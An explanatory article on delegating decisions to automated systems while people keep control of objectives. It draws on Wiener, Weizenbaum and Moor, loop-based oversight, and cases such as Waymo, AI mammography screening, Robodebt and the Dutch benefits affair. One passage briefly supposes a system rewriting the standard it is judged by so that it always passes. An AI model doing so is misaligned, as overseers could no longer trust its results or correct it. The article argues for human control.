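# Delegating decisions to automated systems while keeping control over objectives

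## What it means to delegate a decision but keep the objective

To delegate a decision to an automated system is to give it the authority to make or carry out a choice that a person would otherwise make. People do this because the system is faster, cheaper or more accurate than they are. AI systems already pilot vehicles, make financial trades, regulate dangerous industrial processes and propose diagnoses, as Chai and Railton point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025). The person or organisation that hands over the decision is the delegator, and the objective is what the delegator wants the decisions to achieve. For example, a hospital's objective is that its patients recover. Choosing an antibiotic is a decision, and how good it is depends on how well it helps them recover.

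Someone who delegates a decision usually intends to keep control of the objective. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since at least 1960 about whether that is possible, and for which decisions.

### What changes hands

A taxi passenger who dictates every turn delegates only the driving. A passenger who names the station and lets the driver pick the route also delegates a decision, but keeps the objective. Most people would object if the driver chose the destination too, because the passenger would then have lost control of the objective.

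Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide the sequence more finely, into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A system that predicts heavy traffic on the bridge, or recommends the tunnel, leaves the choice with the driver, at least formally. (Research on stages and levels of automation draws further distinctions of this kind.)

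A person who delegates a decision to a system gives it the authority to decide, which is different from the ability to decide. The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, illustrated the difference with the American presidency. Many people may have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only one person at a time has the power. A computer can likewise have either the ability or the power without the other.

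Chai and Railton observe that a driverless taxi would be useless to the public if riders had to specify every action on the way, and that it could not avoid accidents if it had to consult a human controller first. So the rider chooses the destination and the system works out how to get there. The system's discretion is the range of choices it may make without asking. This discretion provides most of the benefit of delegating, but it also allows the aim to shift without anyone deciding to change it.

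Suppose the passenger enters "Central Station" and wants to catch a train. A toll bridge costs £3 and would save ten minutes. The route planner has to weigh time against money, and suppose it values a minute at 20p. Ten minutes are then worth only £2, so the planner avoids the bridge and the passenger misses the train. The taxi went to Central Station, but the passenger's aim was to be on the platform in time. The planner chose the route for a different aim, a cheap ride with time valued at a fixed rate, which the passenger never chose and probably never saw.

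The system in this example follows its instructions; AI agents that depart from theirs are a separate problem. The passenger could fix this trip by adding a condition, such as arrival by ten past nine. But that condition would not prevent a drop-off on the wrong side of a six-lane road, or driving that makes the passenger sick. Each added condition narrows the system's discretion and takes the passenger some effort, and nobody can list them all in advance.

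### Wiener: being sure of the purpose

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can produce things its makers did not put in. People at the time supposed otherwise, and inferred that the makers could always step in and change the machine's course. Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers. It recorded past games and adjusted the weight it gave to features of the board according to which weightings went with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who had written the learning procedure but not the strategy.

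The speed of machines made this worse. Wiener allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but this might happen long after the machine has finished its task, when criticism has no effect. Human control works by feedback, so a person needs to know in time that something is going wrong, as well as have a way to stop the machine. Wiener compared the lack of such feedback to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the patient's muscles are sound but send back no information about where the limbs are, so the patient falls over.

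Wiener therefore concluded that if people use a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to intervene, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they have given it is the one they actually want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". One of his examples is a computer that learns to fight a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the computer may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country. Another example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which makes so many bottles that nobody will buy that its owner goes bankrupt.

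The bottle factory is the more useful example for most delegators because it is slow. The owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. Someone could have walked in and stopped it on any day of those six months, but the owner had no sign that it was time to. So the condition in Wiener's conclusion, that people cannot interfere effectively, also holds for many systems that are not especially fast, because nobody is looking at the right figure.

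Wiener's advice to "be quite sure" is hard to follow. He himself held that a learning machine produces strategies its designers did not foresee, and people often discover what a stated purpose permits only when they see such a strategy at work. The only method he offered for checking a purpose beforehand was a strenuous use of the imagination. Still, his argument shows how the two safeguards trade off. A badly stated purpose only needs correcting if people can see an error early and undo it easily, but if they can't, almost everything depends on having stated the purpose well.

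### Weizenbaum: tasks to withhold

Joseph Weizenbaum's objection to giving computers certain kinds of work would stand even if the purpose were right and the results were good. In the 1960s, as a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what users typed and turning their sentences back into questions. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, recounts how startled Weizenbaum was by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with it. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, described his later book as an argument that it is immoral to give computers work that "ought to be done only by humans".

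In the central passage, quoted in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that these may sometimes be correct, but he argues that computers would always reach them on bases that "no human being should be willing to accept". He concludes that the limits on what computers should do are ethical and that no technical result can settle them. He ends with the narrower claim that, since nobody now knows how to make computers wise, people should not now give them tasks that demand wisdom.

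The claim about wisdom contains the word "now" twice and would no longer apply if someone found a way to make computers wise. The claim about unacceptable bases is meant to be permanent, so it needs a reason that progress cannot remove. Weizenbaum gave that reason again in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), a reply to a Stanford AI researcher who had attacked the book. He set no upper bound on a computer's intelligence, but argued that because a computer acquires its knowledge of the world through a different history from a human being's, its intelligence must remain alien to ours over a certain range of human affairs.

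The reply also contains an argument that does not depend on how well the computer performs. McCarthy could see no objection to machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm comes with the cure. On this view, being treated by a machine pressures a patient to see himself as a mere object, and accepting the practice would damage a culture's picture of what a human being is. A better program would not reduce this harm, because it comes from delegating the treatment to a machine at all.

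In a 1972 remark that Berry reproduces, Weizenbaum also wrote that once no human is responsible for a machine's output, the people affected have no basis for challenging it. This seems the easiest of his objections to meet in practice, since an organisation can name a responsible person and let people appeal to them. His claim about alien intelligence is the hardest to assess, because he never says exactly which human affairs it covers.

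### Moor: competence for decisions, people for goals

Moor thought that most of this was an empirical question. People can find out how well a computer performs an intellectual task, but in 1979 nobody yet knew the answer for most tasks. The way to find out depends on the decision's standards. Some decisions have clear standards, as when a bettor picks a horse that either wins or doesn't. After enough races, people can judge the bettor by the results, even if the bettor can't explain the picks. Other decisions have fuzzy standards, as when a professor grades essays. There may be no agreed list of correct grades, so an assessor has to look at the reasons for each one.

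Moor's example of a program that could give reasons was MYCIN, which recommended drugs for bacterial infections by applying more than 200 rules to patient information such as test results and allergies. It could explain why it needed a piece of information and how it had reached a conclusion, so a physician could check it case by case. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

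Moor's answer to Weizenbaum rests on the same ground. Moor argued that calling a computer an outsider to human affairs confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor who is a stranger to a community may treat its sick better than anyone born there, and a computer that never has an infection may still choose antibiotics well. If a computer gave outstanding reasons for its legal or psychiatric judgments, it would be hard to maintain that the bases for those judgments must be unacceptable. This seems right against the claim about bases, but it does not answer the argument about psychotherapy, which was about what the arrangement does to the patient. Moor could count that harm among the consequences of delegating, but somebody would have to think to look for it, and it would not show up in a record of cures.

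Competence does not settle everything for Moor either. He considered three rules that people might adopt and found a counterexample to each:

- Computers should never make decisions that people want to make. But if a computer diagnosed illness far better than people do, the lives saved could outweigh the pleasure of deciding.
- Computers should never make decisions that people make more competently. But some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it may be worth a loss of quality.
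- Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. But suppose that computers drove cars far more safely than people, and that accidents soared whenever people took over. There would then be a good case for denying them the override.

Moor's one remaining prohibition was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or how to prioritize them. His examples of such goals are promoting life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. People judge every other decision by these standards, and by definition have no further standard for judging a change in them. Moor did not think this restricted delegation much, since basic goals stay fairly constant and people seldom decide to change them.

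### Whether aims and means come apart

The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2025) objects in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that people cannot keep to this prohibition. She argues that values are intertwined in the decisions computers make, so a computer that makes decisions is already choosing among values.

Valuing a minute of a taxi journey at 20p sets a priority between time and money, even though it looks like a technical setting, and Moor reserves priorities as well as goals for people. Moor's favourite example, a checkers program, hides this problem. Like Wiener's, the program scores a position by adding up weighted features. It is free to change the weights because winning the game, which doesn't depend on how the features are weighted, shows whether a change was an improvement. A taxi service has no such final score, and neither does a hospital that must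 weigh a longer life against more pain. In those cases choosing the weights means choosing the values, so a system that learns its weights from data has in some sense chosen the values before anyone has examined them.

The line still has much in its favour. Moor's distinction between ability and power suggests the best defence, which is to read the prohibition as a rule about authority. The route planner influences how time trades against money on every trip, but that influence does not by itself give it the authority to settle the trade-off. If people can see the 20p, or infer it from the routes, and can replace it with another figure, they still set the priority. Testing provides a second reason to keep the line. To call a system competent is to say that it meets some standard, and a system that could rewrite the standard could always pass. Anyone who wants to judge a delegation by its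 results therefore has to keep control of at least the standard.

If priorities are part of thousands of small choices, as this defence implies, then keeping control of them takes continuing work, and much more of it than Moor expected when he said that the line would limit delegation very little. The work is harder still when nobody wrote the weights down. Chai and Railton note that current AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with many steps, rest on models that acquire their behaviour from large amounts of data by fairly generic learning, without explicit rules. Such a system may contain no explicit figure like the 20p, so people would have to guess at it from the routes the system chooses. Chai and Railton add that people mostly set these systems' goals "for now", but that an agent's goals need not be set by someone else, since humans and other animals revise their own. Designers and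 users therefore have to maintain Moor's prohibition.

### In, on and over the loop

Human oversight refers to arrangements in which people monitor, correct, overrule or stop an automated system. People often describe these arrangements by where the human stands in relation to the loop, the repeating cycle in which a system takes in information, decides, acts and takes in the result.

- A person **in the loop** approves each decision before it takes effect.
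- A person **on the loop** watches while the system acts, and steps in when something looks wrong.
- A person **over the loop** sets the objectives and reviews the overall results.

An invented example shows what each position requires. A city housing office receives 10,000 repair requests a month, and the request form shows which 500 of them concern safety. Ten staff decide how soon to send someone for each request. Each handles 50 requests a day over 20 working days, so together they handle 10 × 50 × 20 = 10,000 a month, exactly the number received. If one of them spends a day on anything else, 50 requests go undecided.

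The office is thinking of giving the work to an automated system. The system would be making a decision if it picked the date of a visit, but only carrying one out if it booked a date already picked. The objective is what the city wants the dates to achieve, presumably that no one gets hurt by a fault a tenant has already reported and that no one waits unreasonably long for other repairs. The city does not intend to delegate that objective. But repair crews are limited, so giving one tenant an earlier date means giving another a later one, and 10,000 dates amount to a ranking of tenants' needs even if no one has written one down.

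With staff in the loop, the system proposes a date and a person approves it, so people still review all 10,000 requests. If approving a date takes as long as choosing one did, the office saves no staff time, and if it takes less, each request gets less human attention than before. With staff on the loop, the dates go out at once and people intervene when they notice a bad one. As Wiener described, the power to stop a mistake is of little use unless the information arrives before the damage. A manager over the loop might look at how long safety requests and other requests waited last month and change the system's instructions. That can correct a wrong priority, but too late to help a tenant whose ceiling fell in on the ninth.

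The office can also combine these arrangements. Staff could decide the 500 safety requests themselves, which at the usual 50 a day would take ten of their combined 200 working days each month. The system could decide the other 9,500, with someone over the loop to check the combined effect of its dates.

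## Learn from tasks already handed over

An organisation thinking of delegating a task can look at what happened when others delegated theirs. Driverless taxis and breast-cancer screening have the best records. AI agents now do some freelance projects as well as professionals but fall short on the rest. Two governments did great harm with automated systems that policed welfare payments.

A machine's error rate is of little use unless the delegator also knows how well people would have done the same work, which is often harder to measure than the machine's performance.

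### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Through June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. At the human rate, there would have been about 1,020 injury crashes over that distance instead of about 180.

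This comparison is open to question because Waymo made it and the human figure depends on several choices. Waymo has to report every injury crash to the federal regulator, but the human figure comes from police records, which miss an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo adjusts the human rate upward. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and the reduction would be about 74%.

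The choice of streets can affect the human crash rate used for comparison even more. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so Waymo weights the human rate toward the districts where its taxis drive most. This seems fair, but it helps raise Waymo's figure for San Francisco to 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. An outside study that used the whole urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes put the human rate there at 1.27.

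Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, carried out that study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. They read companies' written accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, to exclude minor crashes that companies had to report but ordinary drivers don't. Only 22% of the crashes remained. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Reportable crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and they were no lower in Austin, where the cars had driven little.

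Two different methods therefore give almost the same reduction in injury crashes, which answers most of the objection, though the institute still had to get the mileage from Waymo. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody can work out how often their cars crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the driverless crashes the institute counted were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it without driving as well as a careful person.

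A better driver could do little to prevent many of the remaining crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

Neither human benchmark includes freeways. Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025, and on November 11, 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101. Another had apparently tried to get around a highway patrol traffic break, in which officers hold back the cars behind them. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective work. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*,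 reported Waymo's reply that the construction incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The company still suspended freeway rides in all its markets, which was more than the order required, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

In a construction zone, cones and workers replace the usual lane markings. These zones make up a small share of all driving, so an average over hundreds of millions of miles can look excellent even if the cars handle them badly. The crash count would not have revealed the problem here either, since there was no crash. The regulator could act before anyone got hurt because it treated driving into the closure as the failure. It withdrew the system's authority only on freeways, where the problem occurred, and kept it in place on city streets.

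### Breast-cancer screening

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. A trial called MASAI tested whether an AI system could decide which mammograms needed only one reader. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and people still decided which women to call back.

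Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening, so they didn't have to construct a human benchmark as Waymo did. Random assignment made the two groups similar in age, health and other respects, so comparing them shows the effect of reading mammograms with AI support.

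| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening caught. With AI support, it was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, where 6.4 is the rate of screen-detected cancers and 1.55 the rate of interval cancers. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was the same in both groups, so screening with AI support found the additional cancers without causing more false alarms. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. If 100 mammograms normally need 200 readings, they would need 112 with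 AI support, with about 88 mammograms read once and 12 read twice.

The trial does not establish that AI support reduced interval cancers. It was designed to show that AI support was not much worse, with the limit set in advance at 20% more interval cancers. The best estimate was 12% fewer, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% fewer to 18% more, which is just within that limit.

With AI support, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 (first two rows of the table). So most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some may be dangerous tumours caught early, and others may be overdiagnoses, cancers that would never have troubled the patient. The expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the first explanation, because most of the additional cancers were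 small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Only longer follow-up can show how much the women benefited.

Anyone planning a handover can learn as much from how the researchers ran the trial as from its result. They checked for harm partway through, after the first 80,033 women, and found that detection had not dropped. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. They also kept the old method running alongside the new one. Without that comparison, they could not have known whether 1.55 was a good number.

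The trial's reduction in workload may not occur elsewhere. In the United States, a single radiologist commonly reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop. The trial also did not test whether radiologists who read fewer images gradually lose skill.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on a wider mix of work than driving or screening, which each repeat one kind of task. The agents attempted real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, video, architecture and data analysis. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading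 models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The agents of 2025 often failed because they delivered corrupt or empty files, left out parts of the job, or produced drawings of the same building that didn't match each other. Much of their other work was complete but too poor for a professional to hand in. Claude Fable 5.2 fell short on 58.7% of projects, possibly for other reasons. A client would want to know those reasons, because a subtle error in a floor plan is harder to spot than an empty file.

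The value of a 41.3% success rate depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a freelancer charges £200, an agent's attempt costs £10, and checking the result takes £30 worth of the client's time. The client spends £40 on every project and still has to hire the freelancer for 58.7% of them, which adds an average of £117 per project. The total is £157, a saving of £43. If checking takes £80 worth of time, the total rises to £207, and it is cheaper to hire the freelancer straight away. These figures assume that the client notices every failure. A client who can't tell good work from bad doesn't get this saving and will use faulty work more than half the time.

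The average success rate also hides differences between kinds of project. The agent may nearly always succeed or nearly always fail on the one kind a client has, and the client can learn which by trying it on a few projects that a person has already completed.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known publicly as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid welfare. Payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only figures for longer periods, usually a year. When the tax and welfare records disagreed, the system asked the person to explain. If the person didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes years old, the system divided the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

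An invented case with simplified rates shows the error. The payment is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13. She correctly receives 13 × 500 = A$6,500 while she is out of work. The system averages her A$26,000 income over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. Someone earning that amount every fortnight would be entitled to 500 − 0.5 × 900 = A$50. The system therefore calculates that she should have received 13 × 50 = A$650 and bills her for the difference of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

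Averaging gives the right answer for people whose income is steady all year. But people mostly claim unemployment payments because their income has stopped, so the method was least reliable for the people it was used on.

The system applied its rule as written, but the rule was wrong. Its arithmetic did not fit people's actual circumstances, and it broke the law, which required income for the actual fortnight. An official who checked each bill against the rule would have found it correct. More computing power or cleaner code would only have produced the same false debts faster, and speed was already part of the harm. Staff had previously done about 20,000 of these reviews a year, and the automated scheme at its height started about that many a week.

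Some people who challenged their debts won. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept averaging everyone else's income. The practice ended only in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of that court put the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more against about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid a total of about A$751 million. The royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

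### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, people made more of the decisions. The tax authority paid working parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and later checked whether they had qualified. From 2013 it scored new applications for risk using a model trained on past ones that officials had labelled correct or incorrect. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), found that the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that officials received no explanation for high scores.

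People decided what followed an investigation, and the consequences could be ruinous. The authority read the law as all or nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove she had paid the last €500 of her own share might have to return the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Many parents faced demands for tens of thousands of euros, often after officials had wrongly treated them as fraudsters. A parliamentary inquiry described "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

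The model was only partly to blame, because the harsh rule would have hurt parents even if only people had applied it. The model selected which parents would face the rule, and it selected foreign residents disproportionately. Its feedback was also poor. If officials wrongly marked a parent's application as incorrect, that label looked like a correct prediction, and training on it could make the model select more parents like her.

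### A checklist

These few well-documented cases can't show how often delegation succeeds. Failures that hurt people only slightly, or that nobody investigates, leave little record. But the cases suggest what to ask about a task before handing it over.

- Are conditions stable? The system should meet the same kinds of case on which someone has measured it. An average can hide a rare kind of case, such as a closed lane, so the delegator should ask for results on the rare cases separately and keep back those that have none.
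- Is feedback quick and clear? A crash is known within hours. A missed cancer may take two years to appear, and then only a planned comparison can reveal whether the system is at fault.
- Can people reverse an error? A client can throw away a bad drawing before using it. A government can refund a false debt, but not the years that someone spent afraid of it.
- Is the goal measurable? Injuries per mile come close to what people want from safe driving. Money reclaimed is a poor measure of money owed, much as closed tickets in automated customer service may include customers who gave up.
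- Can someone contest the result? The person affected needs to see the reason and be able to answer it without heroic effort. The answer must also reach somebody who can change the rule, since the Australian tribunal corrected single debts while the system produced thousands more.

Few tasks pass every test. Driverless taxis fail the test of whether errors can be reversed, because nobody can undo a death, but a long record and prompt crash reports make up for this. The Robodebt scheme relied on a false rule that the people it harmed had no practical way to change, and nothing else in the scheme made up for that.

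The housing office's 9,500 ordinary repairs are fairly well suited to delegation. Requests for dripping taps are much the same from month to month, the office can measure waiting times, and staff can change a badly chosen date. The arrangement is weak when a tenant reports a burst pipe as a small leak. That request won't be among the 500 marked as safety cases, so the tenant needs a quick way to reach someone with the authority to send a plumber that day.

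## Decide whether the person, the machine or both should decide

Even when a task passes the whole checklist, the delegator still has to choose who decides each case: a person, the machine, or a person who sees the machine's answer first. The third option gives the person more information, and in experiments it has, on average, produced better decisions than the person alone but worse decisions than whichever of the two was better alone.

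An organisation can itself compare how well the person, the machine and the two together decide. It takes past cases whose right answers it knows, has each of the three arrangements decide all of them, and counts the errors. If the cases differ, one arrangement may look better only because it got easier ones. People who judge a case both with and without the machine's help need enough time in between to forget it.

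Suppose staff alone get 70% of cases right, the machine alone gets 80%, and staff who see the machine's answers get 75%. The machine's vendor can truthfully say it raised the staff's accuracy by five points, but the organisation would get more cases right by using the machine alone.

### When a second opinion helps

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put the results on one scale, called g, it divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how much performance varied. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, which would be 6.4 points on a test with a standard deviation of ten points. They fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by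 0.23, or 2.3 points on the same test.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One team found both patterns in experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| | AI alone | Person alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
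| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The outcome therefore depended on how well people judged when to follow the AI, and they suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at this. The figures fit that explanation. On the hotel reviews, where the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, someone who followed the AI on a random 78% of reviews and used their own judgement on the rest would score 0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 55 = 69%, with no skill in choosing when to overrule it. On the birds, a random mixture could score at most 81%. Participants did better than that, so they must have been picking out many of the AI's mistakes.

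Combinations of person and machine did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between fixed options (−0.27), but better when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (0.19). That gain is based on few results and could be due to chance.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Fewer than a tenth of the comparisons also included the AI alone, and in those the combination fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The combination did better where people and AI divided the work, although those studies may have differed in other ways.

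Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) that the 2024 result partly reflects how researchers ran the experiments. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical participant judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback, and people probably can't learn when to distrust a machine without it.

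With feedback, the combination of person and AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure differs clearly from zero. The contrast was larger where the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). The 0.30 is based on only 24 results, and none of the experiments varied feedback on purpose, so Berger and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it caused the difference. Still, their argument gives an organisation a good reason to tell staff how their cases turned out, because staff who work with a system for months can learn its weaknesses only if they hear about the errors.

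Being able to talk to the AI may also help. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Working alone, people got 55.5% right. They then worked through questions in conversation with one of two language models, GPT-4o, which scored 71% alone, or Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 39%. The conversations raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama, and people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. The paper also examined an experiment in which people received a fixed recommendation with an explanation and could not reply to it. On every question that the AI got wrong, those people did worse than people working alone.

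Giving skilled professionals an AI system's predictions does not always improve their decisions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI system that was more accurate than 78% of them. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, because they raised it when the AI was confident and lowered it when the AI was uncertain. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own readings, although both were based on the same X-ray, so they took agreement as stronger confirmation than it was.

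The patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, made the radiologists more accurate. They therefore had useful information to add, but they combined it badly with the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best arrangement would send most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice.

### What an error costs

Accuracy does not settle the choice by itself, because staff time costs money and some errors do far more damage than others. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offered a way to weigh these for systems that detect failures. They compared people and automation by how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, and by what those errors cost. A simpler version with a single error rate is enough for the housing office. The office should hand over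 a class of requests when

machine error rate × cost of an error + machine cost per case

is lower than

staff error rate × cost of an error + staff cost per case.

Suppose staff choose a bad date for 3% of requests and cost €4 per request, which is €200 for a day of 50 requests. The system chooses a bad date for 4% and costs €0.10 per request. If an error costs L euros, the system is cheaper when

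0.04 × L + 0.10 < 0.03 × L + 4

0.01 × L < 3.90

L < 390

The system saves €3.90 per request but makes one more error per hundred requests, so it is worth using if an error costs less than €390. Suppose an error costs €50 on a routine request, perhaps for a wasted visit, and €5,000 on a safety request, where someone may get hurt.

| Expected cost per request | Staff | System |
|---|---|---|
| Routine (€50 per error) | €5.50 | €2.10 |
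| Safety (€5,000 per error) | €154.00 | €200.10 |

Routine requests should go to the system and safety requests should stay with staff. The month's 9,500 routine and 500 safety requests would cost €129,250 if staff decided them all, €120,000 if the system did, and €96,950 if the office divided them this way. An office that only compared staff with the system across all requests would give everything to the system and save €9,250 instead of €32,300.

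The break-even point depends heavily on the gap between the two error rates. If the system's error rate were 5%, the break-even point would fall to €195, and at 3.5% it would rise to €780. Neither change would affect this office's decisions, because an error cost of €50 is well below both figures and one of €5,000 is well above them. But if an error cost €300, the office would need to know the gap precisely, and it would take roughly 5,000 test cases for each arrangement to reliably distinguish a 3% error rate from a 4% one.

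### What the cost rule leaves out

The rule adds up errors regardless of who suffers them. Suppose the system errs on 2% of requests from the four-fifths of tenants who write the city's language fluently, and on 12% of requests from everyone else. The average is still 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%, so the rule gives the same answer as before. The office has to check each group's error rate separately and decide how large a difference it will accept.

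The rule can also underestimate the harm from repeated errors. Ten members of staff make different mistakes, and a colleague may notice some of them. A system that misreads reports of damp will do so for every tenant who has damp, much as the Robodebt scheme made the same mistake for everyone with an uneven income. A family may then wait too long three times in a row, and the third delay may cost far more than €50. But once somebody finds the fault, they can correct it for everyone at once, which is harder with the habits of ten people.

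The €5,000 figure is also a value judgement, because it puts a price on the risk to a tenant. It is therefore one of the priorities the city intends to keep for itself.

The rule also treats every request in a class alike, but the office sometimes puts a request in the wrong class. A burst pipe that a tenant reports as a small leak, for example, counts as routine. Suppose the system relies on the form and mishandles all such hidden emergencies, while staff who read the tenant's description catch half of them. Each hidden emergency then costs 0.5 × €5,000 = €2,500 more under the system. Dividing the requests saves €32,300 a month compared with leaving them all to staff, so just 13 hidden emergencies among the 9,500 routine requests would cancel that saving.

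### Systems that pass on difficult cases

The office could avoid some of this loss through escalation, in which the system passes a case to a person. In one approach, called *learning to defer*, researchers train a system both to answer and to recognise cases that a person would decide better. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) credits the basic method to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020).

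*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the best rule for an existing system: it should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the cost of calling the expert. This applies the cost rule to a single case. In the housing office, a person costs €3.90 more than the system. If an error on a routine request costs €50, calling a person is worthwhile when the system's probability of error is more than 7.8 percentage points higher than the person's (3.90 / 50). For a safety request, where an error costs €5,000, the difference only has to exceed 0.078 points (3.90 / 5,000).

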